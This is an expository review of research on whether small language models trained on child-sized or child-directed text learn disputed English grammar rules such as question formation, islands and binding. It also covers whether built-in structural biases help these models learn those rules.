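An average over all of BLiMP is not the best evidence about the poverty of the stimulus, because the argument concerns particular constructions that children rarely hear. Wilcox and colleagues separated out the tests of constructions that feature in the debate, such as questions with a fronted auxiliary, and found virtually no difference between these tests and the rest. Bazin and colleagues cite newer minimal pairs written for this debate. A GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 0.65 on them and was barely above chance on forming questions. This shows that acceptable scores on BLiMP need not carry over to harder constructions, but it doesn't show that the BabyLM winners would fail on them, because GPT-2 is also much weaker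 than the winners on BLiMP.

The two groups' conclusions are closer than they first appear. Wilcox and colleagues conclude that models can learn robust generalisations from a human-sized corpus, though not yet in a cognitively plausible way. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the challenge has neither refuted nor confirmed the poverty of the stimulus. The BLiMP scores support Wilcox and colleagues' conclusion for many common constructions. The evidence is mixed for rarer ones, and an average score close to human performance cannot show whether models have learned them robustly.

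The comparison with children also depends on the training regime. Bazin and colleagues object that a child hears each sentence once, whereas even a model trained under the current limit goes through its corpus ten times. The organisers had already argued that people remember what they hear and can go on learning from it, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for treating this as equivalent to repeated training. Wilcox and colleagues found that most of the benefit of repetition came in the first 20 passes, which is still more than the current rules allow. Another difficulty is that the most successful models predict hidden words from the words on both sides, whereas a listener hears only what came before. A model trained solely to fill in gaps also does not learn to produce sentences.

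Researchers also disagree about which text is developmentally plausible. Transcribed or scripted speech made up about 56% of the 2023 corpus, but some researchers doubt whether film subtitles should count as speech. Children also listen to books, which contain richer sentences than conversation, but researchers have not agreed on a realistic share for books. CHILDES, which researchers often treat as child-directed speech, also contains a good deal of speech by children. For 2024, GPT-BERT used a custom mixture, with one third from the BabyLM corpus and the rest from educational web pages and a collection of synthetic texts. Only about 19% of it was transcribed speech, and about 10% was speech to children. The 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track used no child-directed speech.

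## Child-directed speech against Wikipedia text

The BabyLM corpora mix several kinds of text, so the competition's results do not show whether the kind of text matters. Other researchers have trained identical models on similar amounts of child-directed speech and Wikipedia text and compared their grammar. If child-directed speech were unusually good training material, that would help explain how children learn language from so few words.

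Child-directed speech and Wikipedia text differ greatly. The table describes the English samples, of 4.3 million words each, used in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025).

| | CHILDES | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length | 6.1 words | 24.9 words |
| Sentences that are questions | 39.8% | 0.07% |
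| Different words, as a share of all words | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Different three-word sequences, as a share of all such sequences | 27.5% | 68.2% |

Short, repetitive sentences might make the basic patterns of a language easier to find. They also leave little room for a phrase between a subject and its verb, so a rule about neighbouring words will fit most of them.

### The poverty of the stimulus in steps

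Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out Chomsky's argument as follows:

1. A learner has to find the correct rule h₀ in a set of possible rules, H = {h₀, h₁, …, hₙ}.
2. The input is finite, noisy and sometimes ambiguous, and it does not rule out most of the wrong rules.
3. Children reliably arrive at h₀ anyway.
4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learning procedure could pick out h₀ from this input.
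5. Children must therefore have biases specific to language that guide them to h₀.

For English questions, h₀ is the hierarchical rule and h₁ is the linear rule.

Step 2 depends on what counts as evidence. Children get very little negative evidence, which shows that a sentence is impossible. Parents do not explain that "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is wrong, for example. Positive evidence, which shows that a sentence is possible, can be direct or indirect. "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" is direct evidence for h₀, because h₁ would have produced a different question. Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang estimated in 2002 that fewer than 0.1% of the sentences children hear provide such direct evidence. Indirect evidence comes from related constructions, such as statements in which a verb agrees with a distant subject.

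Empiricists dispute steps 2 and 4. They hold that the input contains plenty of indirect evidence and that general learning abilities are enough to use it. A Transformer that learned h₀ from what a child hears would show that step 4 fails for that rule.

### Grammar scores from equal amounts of text

Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021) began the case for child-directed speech with *BabyBERTa*. They trained a small masked language model on about 5 million words of American speech to young children. They also wrote Zorro, a test with 23 types of minimal pair. It uses only words that are in the model's small vocabulary and occur about equally often in each of the corpora they compared. BabyBERTa scored 80.5%. RoBERTa-base, which has about fifteen times as many parameters and was trained on 30 billion words, scored 81.0%.

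Most of BabyBERTa's success came from a change to the training method. Models of this type normally have to predict some visible words in the input as well as the hidden ones. Training BabyBERTa to predict only the hidden words raised its score from 56.4% to 80.5%.

To isolate the effect of the text, Huebner and colleagues trained the same model for the same number of steps on three corpora. It averaged 79.0% with news articles that professional writers had simplified for children, 77.2% with child-directed speech and 73.0% with Wikipedia. The Wikipedia corpus had as many sentences as the child-directed one but roughly twice as many words. The models trained on Wikipedia did especially badly on pairs that involve questions, which are rare in Wikipedia text.

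Absolute scores depend heavily on the scoring method. The *BabyBERTa 2* page on Hugging Face gives revised figures of 80.3% for BabyBERTa and 82.6% for RoBERTa-base. When Padovani and colleagues tested two of the released models, they got 66% for the version with the changed training method and 68% for the version without it, so the 24-point benefit disappeared. The two teams calculated sentence probability differently, which may explain much of the discrepancy. Scores for masked models can safely be compared only within a single study.

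Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, used larger corpora of about 29 million words each and trained on 85% of the words. They included the children's own utterances and labelled the speakers. The table gives their Zorro scores for a causal model (GPT-2) and a masked one (RoBERTa).

| Training text | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
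| CHILDES | 78.3% | 58.4% |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 60.8% |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 62.6% |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 59.4% |
| Conversations with children written by GPT-4 | 78.5% | 78.5% |

For GPT-2, child-directed speech and Wikipedia tied in this study, since the difference of 0.1 points is well within the variation between seeds. Later papers nevertheless cite it as showing that child-directed speech is worse. Both corpora gave worse results than subtitles and the BabyLM mixture, so variety seems to have helped more than simplicity. CHILDES did clearly worse than Wikipedia only on a test of word meaning, which measured how well the model's similarity scores correlated with people's judgements (0.24 for CHILDES and 0.32 for Wikipedia).

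Feng and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on the CHILDES conversations in order of the children's age. It scored 75.6% with this order, 77.6% with the reverse order and 76.9% with a random order. Shuffling the utterances within each conversation lowered the score by about one point. They conclude that children's efficiency probably comes from how they learn rather than from better data.

### Questions up, distant agreement down

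Padovani and colleagues trained causal and masked models from scratch in English, French and German, with three seeds each. The corpora contained 4.3 million words for English, 2.3 million for French and 3.8 million for German. They tested subject-verb agreement with CLAMS, a multilingual set of minimal pairs.

| Test | Causal, CHILDES | Causal, Wikipedia | Masked, CHILDES | Masked, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
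| BLiMP | 61% | 61% | 59% | 59% |
| Zorro | 76% | 69% | 66% | 67% |
| Agreement, English | 60% | 71% | 57% | 63% |
| Agreement, French | 64% | 80% | 59% | 69% |
| Agreement, German | 69% | 81% | 70% | 75% |

Training on child-directed speech gives better results than training on Wikipedia text in only one case, the causal model on Zorro. The paper's text also describes a modest advantage for the masked model on Zorro, but the reported averages are one point higher for Wikipedia text.

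The causal model's scores on individual parts of Zorro explain the seven-point lead.

| Part of Zorro | CHILDES | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in questions, with a misleading noun nearby | 91% | 31% |
| Words like "ever" in questions | 65% | 8% |
| Agreement in simple questions | 80% | 58% |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 61% | 72% |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 55% | 83% |

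The first two rows account for five of the seven points. A model that has seen almost no questions predictably fails on them, so its failure is weak evidence about how well it represents phrases. In the last row, the case of the keys and the cabinet, the model trained on child-directed speech was barely better than guessing, while the one trained on Wikipedia was right five times out of six.

Familiar words could still have distorted the comparison. "Daddy" occurs about 7,000 times in the English CHILDES sample and five times in the Wikipedia one, whereas "president" is far commoner in Wikipedia. Padovani and colleagues therefore built a new test, FIT-CLAMS. They took nouns and verbs that occur in both corpora, sorted them into ten frequency bands, and wrote one set of pairs with words chosen according to their frequency in CHILDES and another according to Wikipedia. The verb stays the same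 within a pair and only the subject changes, as in "the farmer next to the guards arrives" and "the farmers next to the guards arrives". The score for a verb v is

ΔP(v) = log P(v | c⁺) − log P(v | c⁻)

where c⁺ is the context with the correct subject and c⁻ the one with the wrong subject. The model passes if the result is above zero.

| Language | CHILDES model, CHILDES words | CHILDES model, Wikipedia words | Wikipedia model, CHILDES words | Wikipedia model, Wikipedia words |
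|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63% | 63% | 72% | 75% |
| French | 78% | 67% | 86% | 88% |
| German | 73% | 69% | 83% | 82% |

Models trained on Wikipedia did better than models trained on child-directed speech, even when the test sentences used words chosen from the child-directed corpus. Padovani and colleagues suggest that varied text forces a model to form general rules because it can't rely on memorised words, as it can with repetitive text. To test this, they calculated how much of each model's preferences word frequency alone could predict. The more accurate models depended less on frequency, but the correlation was weak (−0.34) and could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

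Agreement may also be an unfavourable test for child-directed speech, because adults sometimes leave out verb endings when talking to children, which makes the evidence for agreement noisier. The results still fit Qin and colleagues' finding that, in artificial languages, Transformers did not learn the hierarchical rule from short sentences with the verb next to its subject.

Results from other settings also conflict. Suchir Salhan and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on CHILDES beat models trained on Wikipedia in French, German, Chinese and Japanese. Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025), in *BabyBabelLM*, summarise German experiments in which fragmentary sentences helped models learn words and complex ones helped them learn syntax. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model on 10 million words of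 exchanges between children and caregivers. It scored lower than a baseline model on grammar (56% against 72% on BLiMP, and 66% against 78% on Zorro) but was better at telling a real reply from a random one (64% against 58%).

### English questions from what children hear

The poverty of the stimulus argument concerns particular rules, so a general grammar score is weak evidence about it. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) tested the rule for forming questions on models trained only on speech to children. They removed the children's utterances from the North American part of CHILDES, which left 9.6 million words, and used about 8.5 million for training. American children hear roughly 10 to 33 million words by age three. LSTMs and Transformers, each trained with ten random seeds, predicted held-out text better than a 5-gram model, so they had learned the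 ordinary patterns of the corpus.

The first test gave the models six questions made from one statement. From "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the researchers moved either the first or the main auxiliary to the front, and deleted the first, the main or neither from its old place. Three of the results were:

- "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", which is correct
- "Has the dog who seen a boy did try?", which follows the linear rule
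- "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which fronts the first auxiliary but deletes the main one

Both kinds of network most often gave the highest probability to the third type. The correct type was their second-rarest choice. Two of the six types involve only the main auxiliary. Both move it to the front, but only one deletes it from its original position. Transformers chose one of these two types in 27% of cases, compared with 33% expected by chance. The summary that the models learned the linear rule simplifies this result, because the type they chose most often mixes the two rules.

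In a second experiment, the networks trained on 10,870 pairs of statements and questions from children's conversations in CHILDES. On new pairs from the same source, the Transformers nearly always began the question with the right word, and they produced the whole question correctly 87% of the time. When the statement had a relative clause in its subject, they followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Training them first to predict the rest of CHILDES made them slightly less hierarchical. The results also depended on which auxiliaries the statement contained. For some pairs of auxiliaries, a model usually began the question with the same one regardless of its position in the statement, and for others it usually began with a word that was not in the statement.

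Yedetore and colleagues use these results to sort out four positions on what a learner needs in order to learn the rule from children's input:

1. no particular bias at all
2. any bias that lets it capture the statistics of the input
3. some general-purpose bias, though not every such bias will do
4. a specific bias towards hierarchical structure

The first was never plausible, since a model that looks only at pairs of neighbouring words cannot learn long-distance rules from any text. The experiment refutes the second, because the networks captured the statistics and still got the questions wrong. It does not distinguish between the third and the fourth. Yedetore and colleagues lean towards the fourth because they consider LSTMs and Transformers the best general-purpose learners available, but two designs trained on words alone are weak evidence for it. Children also hear intonation, see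 what people are talking about and interact with them, and Yedetore and Kim later found that pairing sentences with meanings made Transformers more likely to learn the hierarchical rule.

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the same kind of text. They pretrained versions of T5 on either 5 million words from CHILDES or about 10 million words of Wikipedia text, which contained a similar number of sentences. They then fine-tuned each model on the ambiguous questions or passives that Mueller and colleagues had used in 2022. Pretraining on simpler language led to a preference for the hierarchical rule with about a tenth as much text as pretraining on web pages or Wikipedia.

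The two studies measure different things. Yedetore and colleagues trained models on questions that people had asked children, while Mueller and Linzen tested which rule a pretrained model adopts when given a large, clean set of examples for a new task. The T5 models also had a separate encoder and learned by restoring missing spans of text. Child-directed speech may therefore prepare a model to prefer the hierarchical rule without containing enough evidence for the model to apply it to questions without such examples. Running both tests on both sets of models could show whether this is so.

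### PoSH-Bench

Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench to compare several of the disputed rules under the same conditions. It covers four phenomena, divided into nine subtypes with 500 minimal pairs each.

| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? | three kinds of relative clause |
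| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | adjunct, "wh" and complex noun phrase |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. | locality and command |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? | one |

An island is a part of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of. In the second row, the island is the adjunct "after seeing Jack". Binding concerns which noun a word like "herself" can refer to. In the last row, "who" would have to be the subject of "laugh", as in "Who do you want to laugh?", and English does not allow "want" and "to" to contract when that subject position falls between them.

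The training corpora contain 10, 30, 50 or 100 million words. In those of up to 50 million words, about three quarters of the text is transcribed speech, but much of that is subtitles and conversation between adults. CHILDES makes up 4 million words of the 10-million-word corpus and only 9 million of the 50-million-word corpus. The corpora resemble a child's input in a broad sense, so the results are not directly comparable with those from CHILDES alone.

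Each corpus size up to 50 million words has two versions. One leaves out all the direct evidence for question formation and binding that a program could find. In the other, Yang and colleagues put those sentences back at their natural rate. Islands and "wanna" have no direct evidence that a program could remove. The program marked 0.22% of sentences as direct evidence for questions and 0.067% for binding. A corpus of 10 million words therefore contains at most about 3,000 informative questions, and probably fewer, because the program was designed to err towards removing too much. Matching amounts of Wikipedia text served as a third condition. The researchers trained Transformers and LSTMs with three seeds each, and a 5-gram model.

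### Above chance without structure

In the first experiment, the Transformers trained on text without direct evidence scored significantly above 50% on all four phenomena after only 10 million words. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the models can extract hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone, but the 5-gram model's scores show that this conclusion does not follow.

| Phenomenon | 5-gram, 10 million words | Transformer, 10 million | 5-gram, 50 million | Transformer, 50 million |
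|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 60.7% | 55.7% | 56.9% | 53.8% |
| Islands | 58.3% | 68.2% | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| Binding | 45.3% | 52.8% | 43.1% | 65.1% |
| "Wanna" | 77.4% | 77.7% | 74.6% | 84.9% |

The 5-gram model did better than the Transformer on question formation at both 10 million and 50 million words, even though it cannot represent a relative clause. On "wanna", the two models performed equally well at 10 million words. In "Who do you wanna laugh?", the question word is among the four words before "laugh", so a 5-gram model can choose the right sentence in the pair from familiar word combinations. Averaged over the four phenomena, the Transformer scored 3 points higher at 10 million words and 10 points higher at 50 million.

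The clearest advantage is on islands, but word-pair frequencies can also explain some of it. The "wh" subtype contrasts "What did the girl see that he likes?" with "What did the girl see whether he likes?" A model that has often seen "see that" and rarely "see whether" can choose correctly without having learned anything about islands. One 5-gram model, trained on 50 million words with the direct evidence restored, got all 500 of these pairs right. On complex noun phrases, where such cues are less helpful, the Transformer scored 37% after 10 million words and 42% after 50 million, both below chance.

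Binding scores improve with more text, but the two subtypes suggest that the models probably learned to match the reflexive to the nearest noun. In the locality pairs where a model must choose between "himself" and "herself", the right choice always matches the nearest noun. In the command pairs, it does so in only half of the templates. One of the exceptions is "The girl said that the man who saw the woman likes himself." If the templates are equally common, a nearest-noun rule would score about 50% on command. The Transformers trained on 100 million words scored 91% on locality and 55% on command. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 96% and 59%. Most of the average binding scores of 73% and 78% could therefore come from the same shortcut that produces "the key to the cabinets are", rather than from partial knowledge of the binding rule.

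The question-formation pairs may understate what a model knows, because the acceptable sentences contain sequences such as "did read", which are unusual outside questions and lower a sentence's probability for reasons unrelated to the rule. But if the rule were gradually emerging, the scores should have improved with more text. With direct evidence included, they went from 55% at 10 million words to 52% at 100 million. Yedetore and colleagues had worried that their corpus was too small, but these results suggest that ten times as much child-like text would not have been enough.

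### Child-like text against Wikipedia in PoSH-Bench

The second experiment compares the corpora. Yang and colleagues report that neural models trained on child-like text consistently outperformed those trained on Wikipedia on binding, question formation and "wanna". Their Transformer scores contradict this for question formation and partly for binding. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for child-like text with direct evidence and the second is for Wikipedia.

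| Words | Question formation | Islands | Binding | "Wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 55.0% / 61.0% | 67.9% / 68.0% | 53.4% / 45.7% | 64.9% / 25.6% |
| 30 million | 53.3% / 59.2% | 78.9% / 76.1% | 57.3% / 63.1% | 61.5% / 52.4% |
| 50 million | 54.1% / 58.7% | 76.2% / 75.7% | 62.1% / 61.7% | 75.2% / 51.4% |
| 100 million | 51.9% / 60.4% | 81.5% / 77.5% | 73.1% / 60.7% | 92.1% / 65.7% |

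Wikipedia was better for question formation at every size, by 5 to 9 points, even though it contains almost no questions. The LSTMs showed the same pattern. Wikipedia's longer sentences put more material between subjects and verbs, which may help a model keep track of the main clause. The paper's statistical model matches its table better than its written account does. The model gives child-like text an overall advantage of 0.27 log-odds, but an adjustment of −0.26 for question formation almost cancels it.

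Most of the overall advantage of child-like text comes from "wanna", which occurs in only 0.011% of the sentences in the largest Wikipedia corpus. GPT-2, also trained mainly on written text, scored just 44% on it. A model that has barely seen a word can hardly learn where that word may not appear. Binding at 100 million words is better evidence for child-like text, which leads by 12 points, although nearly two thirds of the "child-like" corpus is written text at that size.

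Restoring the direct evidence had no consistent effect. For question formation, the Transformers' scores with and without it differed by less than two points at each model size. The models had hardly learned the rule in either condition, so this result does not show that indirect evidence is enough. Comparing two kinds of evidence requires a rule that the model can learn from at least one of them.

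Removing direct evidence even seemed to improve results on "wanna", by 9 to 13 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that deleting so many questions made the remaining ones with "wanna" more prominent. Chance is a more likely explanation, because there were only three seeds and standard deviations were as high as 14 points. The program also deleted only about 0.3% of all sentences, which would raise the share of any other kind by the same proportion.

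### Children's scores and GPT-5.4's

Yang and colleagues set their results beside earlier experiments with children. The Transformers in the table trained on child-like text that included direct evidence.

| Phenomenon | Younger children | Older children | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 100 million | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 38% (3 to 4½ years) | 80% (4½ to 6) | 55% | 52% | 99% |
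| Adjunct islands | 67% (3) | 78% (4) | 70% | 94% | 96% |
| Complex noun phrase islands | 55% (3 to 4) | 93% (4 to 5) | 43% | 65% | 96% |
| Binding | 58% (4 to 4½) | 89% (6 to 6½) | 53% | 73% | 100% |

The columns come from different tasks. Children had to produce sentences or act them out with toys, so a score of 38% on questions is not below chance, as it would be if they had chosen between two sentences. GPT-5.4 was asked directly which of two sentences was grammatical. The trends are still informative. Children improved sharply on questions within about two years, while the Transformers did not improve with ten times as much text. On adjunct islands, the Transformers ended with a higher score than the four-year-olds.

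GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on all nine subtypes, including 99% on the command pairs where the nearest-noun rule fails. The small models' failures therefore don't apply to language models in general, and the pairs themselves are mostly sound. But GPT-5.4 was trained on vastly more text than any child encounters, including plenty of direct evidence, so its success doesn't address the poverty of the stimulus argument. The same researchers also built biases into their small models, which raised scores on general grammar tests more reliably than on PoSH-Bench.

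### Learning from related constructions

Stronger support for indirect evidence comes from filtered-corpus training. Researchers choose a construction that a model can otherwise learn, delete every example of it from a corpus, train a new model on what remains, and test whether the new model still prefers the acceptable form. If it does, it must have learned that preference from something else.

Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days" in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024). These phrases are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Models that had never seen such a phrase still preferred it to versions with the words in the wrong order. The models seem to have generalised from more common phrases such as "a few days", where "a" also precedes a plural. This gives empiricists a concrete mechanism by which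 a construction absent from the input can still be learned from others that share its parts.

Abhinav Patil and colleagues (2024) applied the method to many of the phenomena in BLiMP, including binding and islands. Both LSTMs and Transformers did surprisingly well on constructions that had been filtered out of their training text. The two studies make it hard to argue that a rule is unlearnable just because direct examples are missing. They are weaker evidence about children, because Patil and colleagues trained on text written for adults and the phrase in Misra and Mahowald's study is not one of the classic cases in the debate. Learning "a beautiful five days" from "a few days" also involves extending a pattern within a short phrase, which may be easier than finding the main auxiliary after a relative clause.

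Results on filler-gap dependencies are less encouraging. A filler-gap dependency links a question word to the place in the sentence where it belongs, as "what" belongs after "like" in "What did the girl like?" Island constraints limit such links. Chi-Yun Chang and colleagues reported in *Mind the Gap* (2025) that models trained on 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM text did not acquire "wh" or adjunct island constraints. But in PoSH-Bench, Transformers scored 94% on "wh" islands after training on 10 million words.

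Chang and colleagues used a stricter test, and the 5-gram model's perfect score on the same subtype suggests that PoSH-Bench is too lenient there. Models can also be tested on exceptions to the limits. "What did you file before reading?" is acceptable even though "reading" lacks its object inside an adjunct, because "file" lacks one too. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir found in 2024 that language models missed exceptions like this. A model can pass a simple island test just by assigning low probability to certain word sequences, but it has to keep track of both gaps to get the exceptions right.

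## Building in a preference for structure

Small Transformers trained only on child-like text did not learn the disputed rules of English, so some researchers also change the model. In McCoy, Frank and Linzen's experiments, networks with a built-in tree structure learned the hierarchical rule, and a similar bias might let a Transformer learn such rules from less text.

Yang and colleagues tested this in their third experiment with PoSH-Bench. They added three biases to the same small Transformer of about 30 million parameters. They trained each version for ten passes through 10 million words of child-like text, with three random seeds.

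### Three biases

The weakest bias comes from training the model to predict strings of brackets for 2,000 steps before training it on English. Every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later in the string, so the model must keep track of which brackets are still open. Similarly, when a relative clause separates an English subject from its verb, the model must keep track of the subject. In ordinary Dyck strings, such as ( [ ] ), the brackets nest. Yang and colleagues used shuffled Dyck strings, where brackets of different types may also cross, as in ( [ ) ].

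The strongest bias uses parse trees, in a method that Yoshida, Someya and Oseki (2024), in *Tree-Planted Transformers*, introduced. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance D between two words is the number of links on the path between them. When the model is about to predict word i + 1, the method gives each earlier word j a target share of attention:

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−D(i+1, j)) / Σₖ exp(−D(i+1, k))

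In "The keys to the cabinet are here", the verb "are" is one link away from "keys" and three from "cabinet". The targets come to 52% for "keys" and 7% for "cabinet", although "cabinet" is right next to the verb. Training then lowers the sum of two losses:

loss = prediction loss + λ · KL(S ‖ W)

W stands for the actual attention weights of a chosen head, KL measures how far they are from the targets, and λ sets the strength of the supervision. The model needs a parser during training but not afterwards.

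The third bias is a limited memory that expands during training. It follows an old idea in psychology, that children learn grammar well partly because they can hold only a few words in mind. Yang and colleagues took the method from Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*. It subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance in words:

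aᵢⱼ ∝ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ − rᵗ · (i − j))

Here t is the number of the current pass through the corpus and r is 0.6, so the penalty shrinks with each pass. When the model predicts "are", "keys" is three words further back than "cabinet". If t starts at 1, the penalty cuts the weight of "keys" relative to "cabinet" to 17% of its normal value in the first pass, 79% in the fifth and 98% in the tenth. The bias therefore favours the nearest noun early in training.

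### Broad gains, uneven effects on the disputed rules

Tree supervision gave the best results on BLiMP, Zorro and SCaMP, three broad grammar tests made up of minimal pairs, and the fading memory limit came second. On PoSH-Bench, the differences between the biases were much smaller and less consistent. Tree supervision had a slight overall lead there, mainly because of question formation. It also did best on binding, both on PoSH-Bench and in the other tests. It did not help with islands, where the best combination was bracket training with the fading memory limit.

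Yang and colleagues suggest that the disputed rules may require several biases working together, or that other versions of the same biases would do better. The tree targets may also suit some rules better than others. They direct attention to words that are close in the tree, which helps a model find the subject of a verb. But islands depend on which links are impossible, and the targets contain no direct information about that.

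The versions differed in more than their biases. The tree-supervised model trained on single sentences, which resemble the test items, while the others trained on longer stretches of text. The model with the fading limit had a context of only 32 tokens, compared with 512 in the standard setup, so its memory was still short when the penalty had almost disappeared. It also used a batch size of 512 instead of 32. Some of the differences in scores could come from these settings.

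### Brackets, music and grammars before English

The most detailed evidence on bracket training comes from Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. They trained a Transformer with 160 million parameters briefly on other data, then for 10,000 steps on English web text. The table gives the later loss on web text (lower is better), the BLiMP score, and the number of English steps each first-phase step replaced, which is negative where the first phase did harm.

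| First phase | Loss | BLiMP | English steps replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0% | – |
| Random numbers | 3.798 | 71.2% | −6.0 |
| Strings that repeat themselves | 3.792 | 71.4% | −0.3 |
| Other English web text | 3.754 | 71.0% | 6.7 |
| Nested brackets, one type | 3.760 | 71.7% | 3.0 |
| Nested brackets, 64 types | 3.743 | 71.9% | 3.6 |
| Crossing brackets, 64 types | 3.741 | 71.8% | 7.2 |

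Hu and colleagues predicted that the best strings would have hierarchical dependencies and be easy for Transformers to learn in a way that generalises to longer strings. Crossing brackets meet the second condition because a model can check them by keeping a separate count for each type. To check nested brackets of several types, it must also remember the order in which they opened. The two kinds led to nearly the same final loss, but the first phase needed 500 steps with crossing brackets and 1,000 with nested ones.

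It is doubtful that this counts as a preference for hierarchy, because crossing pairs do not form a tree. They may just give the model practice in linking distant items. The matching rule seems to matter, since strings with the same three-symbol statistics but no matching rule helped less. The model also reused part of what it had learned. Hu and colleagues identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After the model had trained on English, these heads alone gave better predictions and BLiMP scores than a random half did.

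Most of the benefit at this size does not depend on brackets. The 500 bracket steps replaced 3,575 English steps (7.15 each), a net saving of 31% of the training. In the control, a first phase of 500 steps on other English text saved 28% by the same calculation. The improvement in BLiMP, from 71.0% ± 1.1 without a first phase to 71.8% ± 0.7 with crossing brackets, is also within the variation between runs.

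With a bracket phase, a larger model of one billion parameters needed 33% fewer tokens to reach the same loss. It took 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, compared with 1.63 billion tokens of English alone. The model with the bracket phase also did better on BLiMP.

*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of first phases. Models the size of the smallest GPT-2 were trained first on artificial phrase-structure grammars, piano music, protein sequences or cellular automata (rows of cells that change by fixed local rules), and then on English, Dutch and Chinese text from the BabyLM corpora. The best first phases let a model reach the baseline's final loss with about 60% of the tokens.

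This advantage did not carry over reliably to grammar. None of the non-language sources clearly changed average benchmark scores, and even on tasks that test syntax the gains were at most two percentage points. Music lowered the loss as much as the phrase-structure grammars did, so the benefit does not seem to depend on a tree grammar. English Wikipedia text worked better than any non-language source, raising scores on tests without fine-tuning by an estimated 1.2 points (95% interval 0.6 to 1.9).

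Veitsman and colleagues also measured how much the attention weights changed during the later language training. The weights changed least in the models with the largest reductions in loss (r = 0.96). Structured data may therefore provide a better starting point for predicting text without giving the model a lasting preference for hierarchical rules.

### Predicting words and trees together

A syntactic language model generates a sentence and its parse tree at the same time. It alternates between adding words and opening or closing phrases, so it assigns a probability to each combination of a sentence x and a tree y. To get the probability of the sentence alone, one has to add up all its possible trees:

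p(x) = Σ_y p(x, y)

In 2021 Peng Qian and colleagues built two Transformers of this kind. One predicts words and phrase boundaries in a single sequence. The other also restricts some attention heads according to the part of the tree built so far. Yoshida and colleagues compared both with their own method on SyntaxGym, a test of grammatical expectations that includes agreement and centre embedding. All but the last two models in the table were trained on the same 1.8 million sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*.

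| Model | SyntaxGym |
|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 71.7% |
| Attention supervised with random distances | 69.0% |
| Attention supervised with distances in word order | 70.1% |
| Attention supervised with dependency trees | 77.1% |
| Joint model, one tree per sentence | 42.2% |
| Joint model, search with up to 100 partial trees | 73.2% |
| Joint model with restricted attention, same search | 74.6% |
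| Transformer Grammar, 300 candidate trees | 82.5% |
| GPT-2, at least 250 times as much text | 78.4% |
| Chinchilla, a much larger model and corpus | 79.7% |

The joint models scored only slightly above the plain Transformer, and only with a compute-intensive search. With a single tree, their estimates of a sentence's probability were too poor to be useful. Transformer Grammars, a related design from 2022, scored considerably higher and also outscored Chinchilla. This is the strongest result for built-in structure on the test, but it required hundreds of candidate trees from an external parser for every sentence.

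Tree-supervised attention scored 5.4 points higher than the plain model on SyntaxGym, without extra computation at inference. Controls with random and word-order distances show that the gain depends on the trees, not just on the additional loss. The supervised model was no better at predicting ordinary text. The averages come from only two seeds, and λ = 0.5 was the best of five values on SyntaxGym itself, so choosing it may slightly overstate the gain.

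More supervision did not always improve grammatical accuracy, which fell when λ rose above 0.5 and was higher with one supervised head than with several. Dependency trees also worked better than phrase-structure trees, which scored 75.8%. Yoshida and colleagues attribute this partly to subject-verb agreement. In the dependency tree for "the author next to the senators is good", the head noun "author" is closer to the verb than any other word is, but in the phrase-structure tree it ties with "the" and "to".

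### Trees that the model finds itself

The Tree Transformer, a design from 2019, does without a parser. It learns a probability aₖ that word k and the next word belong to the same phrase, and multiplies the usual attention between words i and j by

Cᵢⱼ = aᵢ · aᵢ₊₁ · … · aⱼ₋₁

In the lower layers, little information can then pass between words in different phrases. The probabilities rise from layer to layer, so phrases merge until one phrase covers the whole sentence.

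*Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* reports that this mechanism did not find useful phrases. After training on 51 million tokens, the probabilities in the lowest layer were close to 50% at every position, so they hardly favoured any grouping. The small differences between them led the model to join "the" with a following adjective before joining the adjective with its noun. The model kept relative clauses together in only about 5% of the test sentences.

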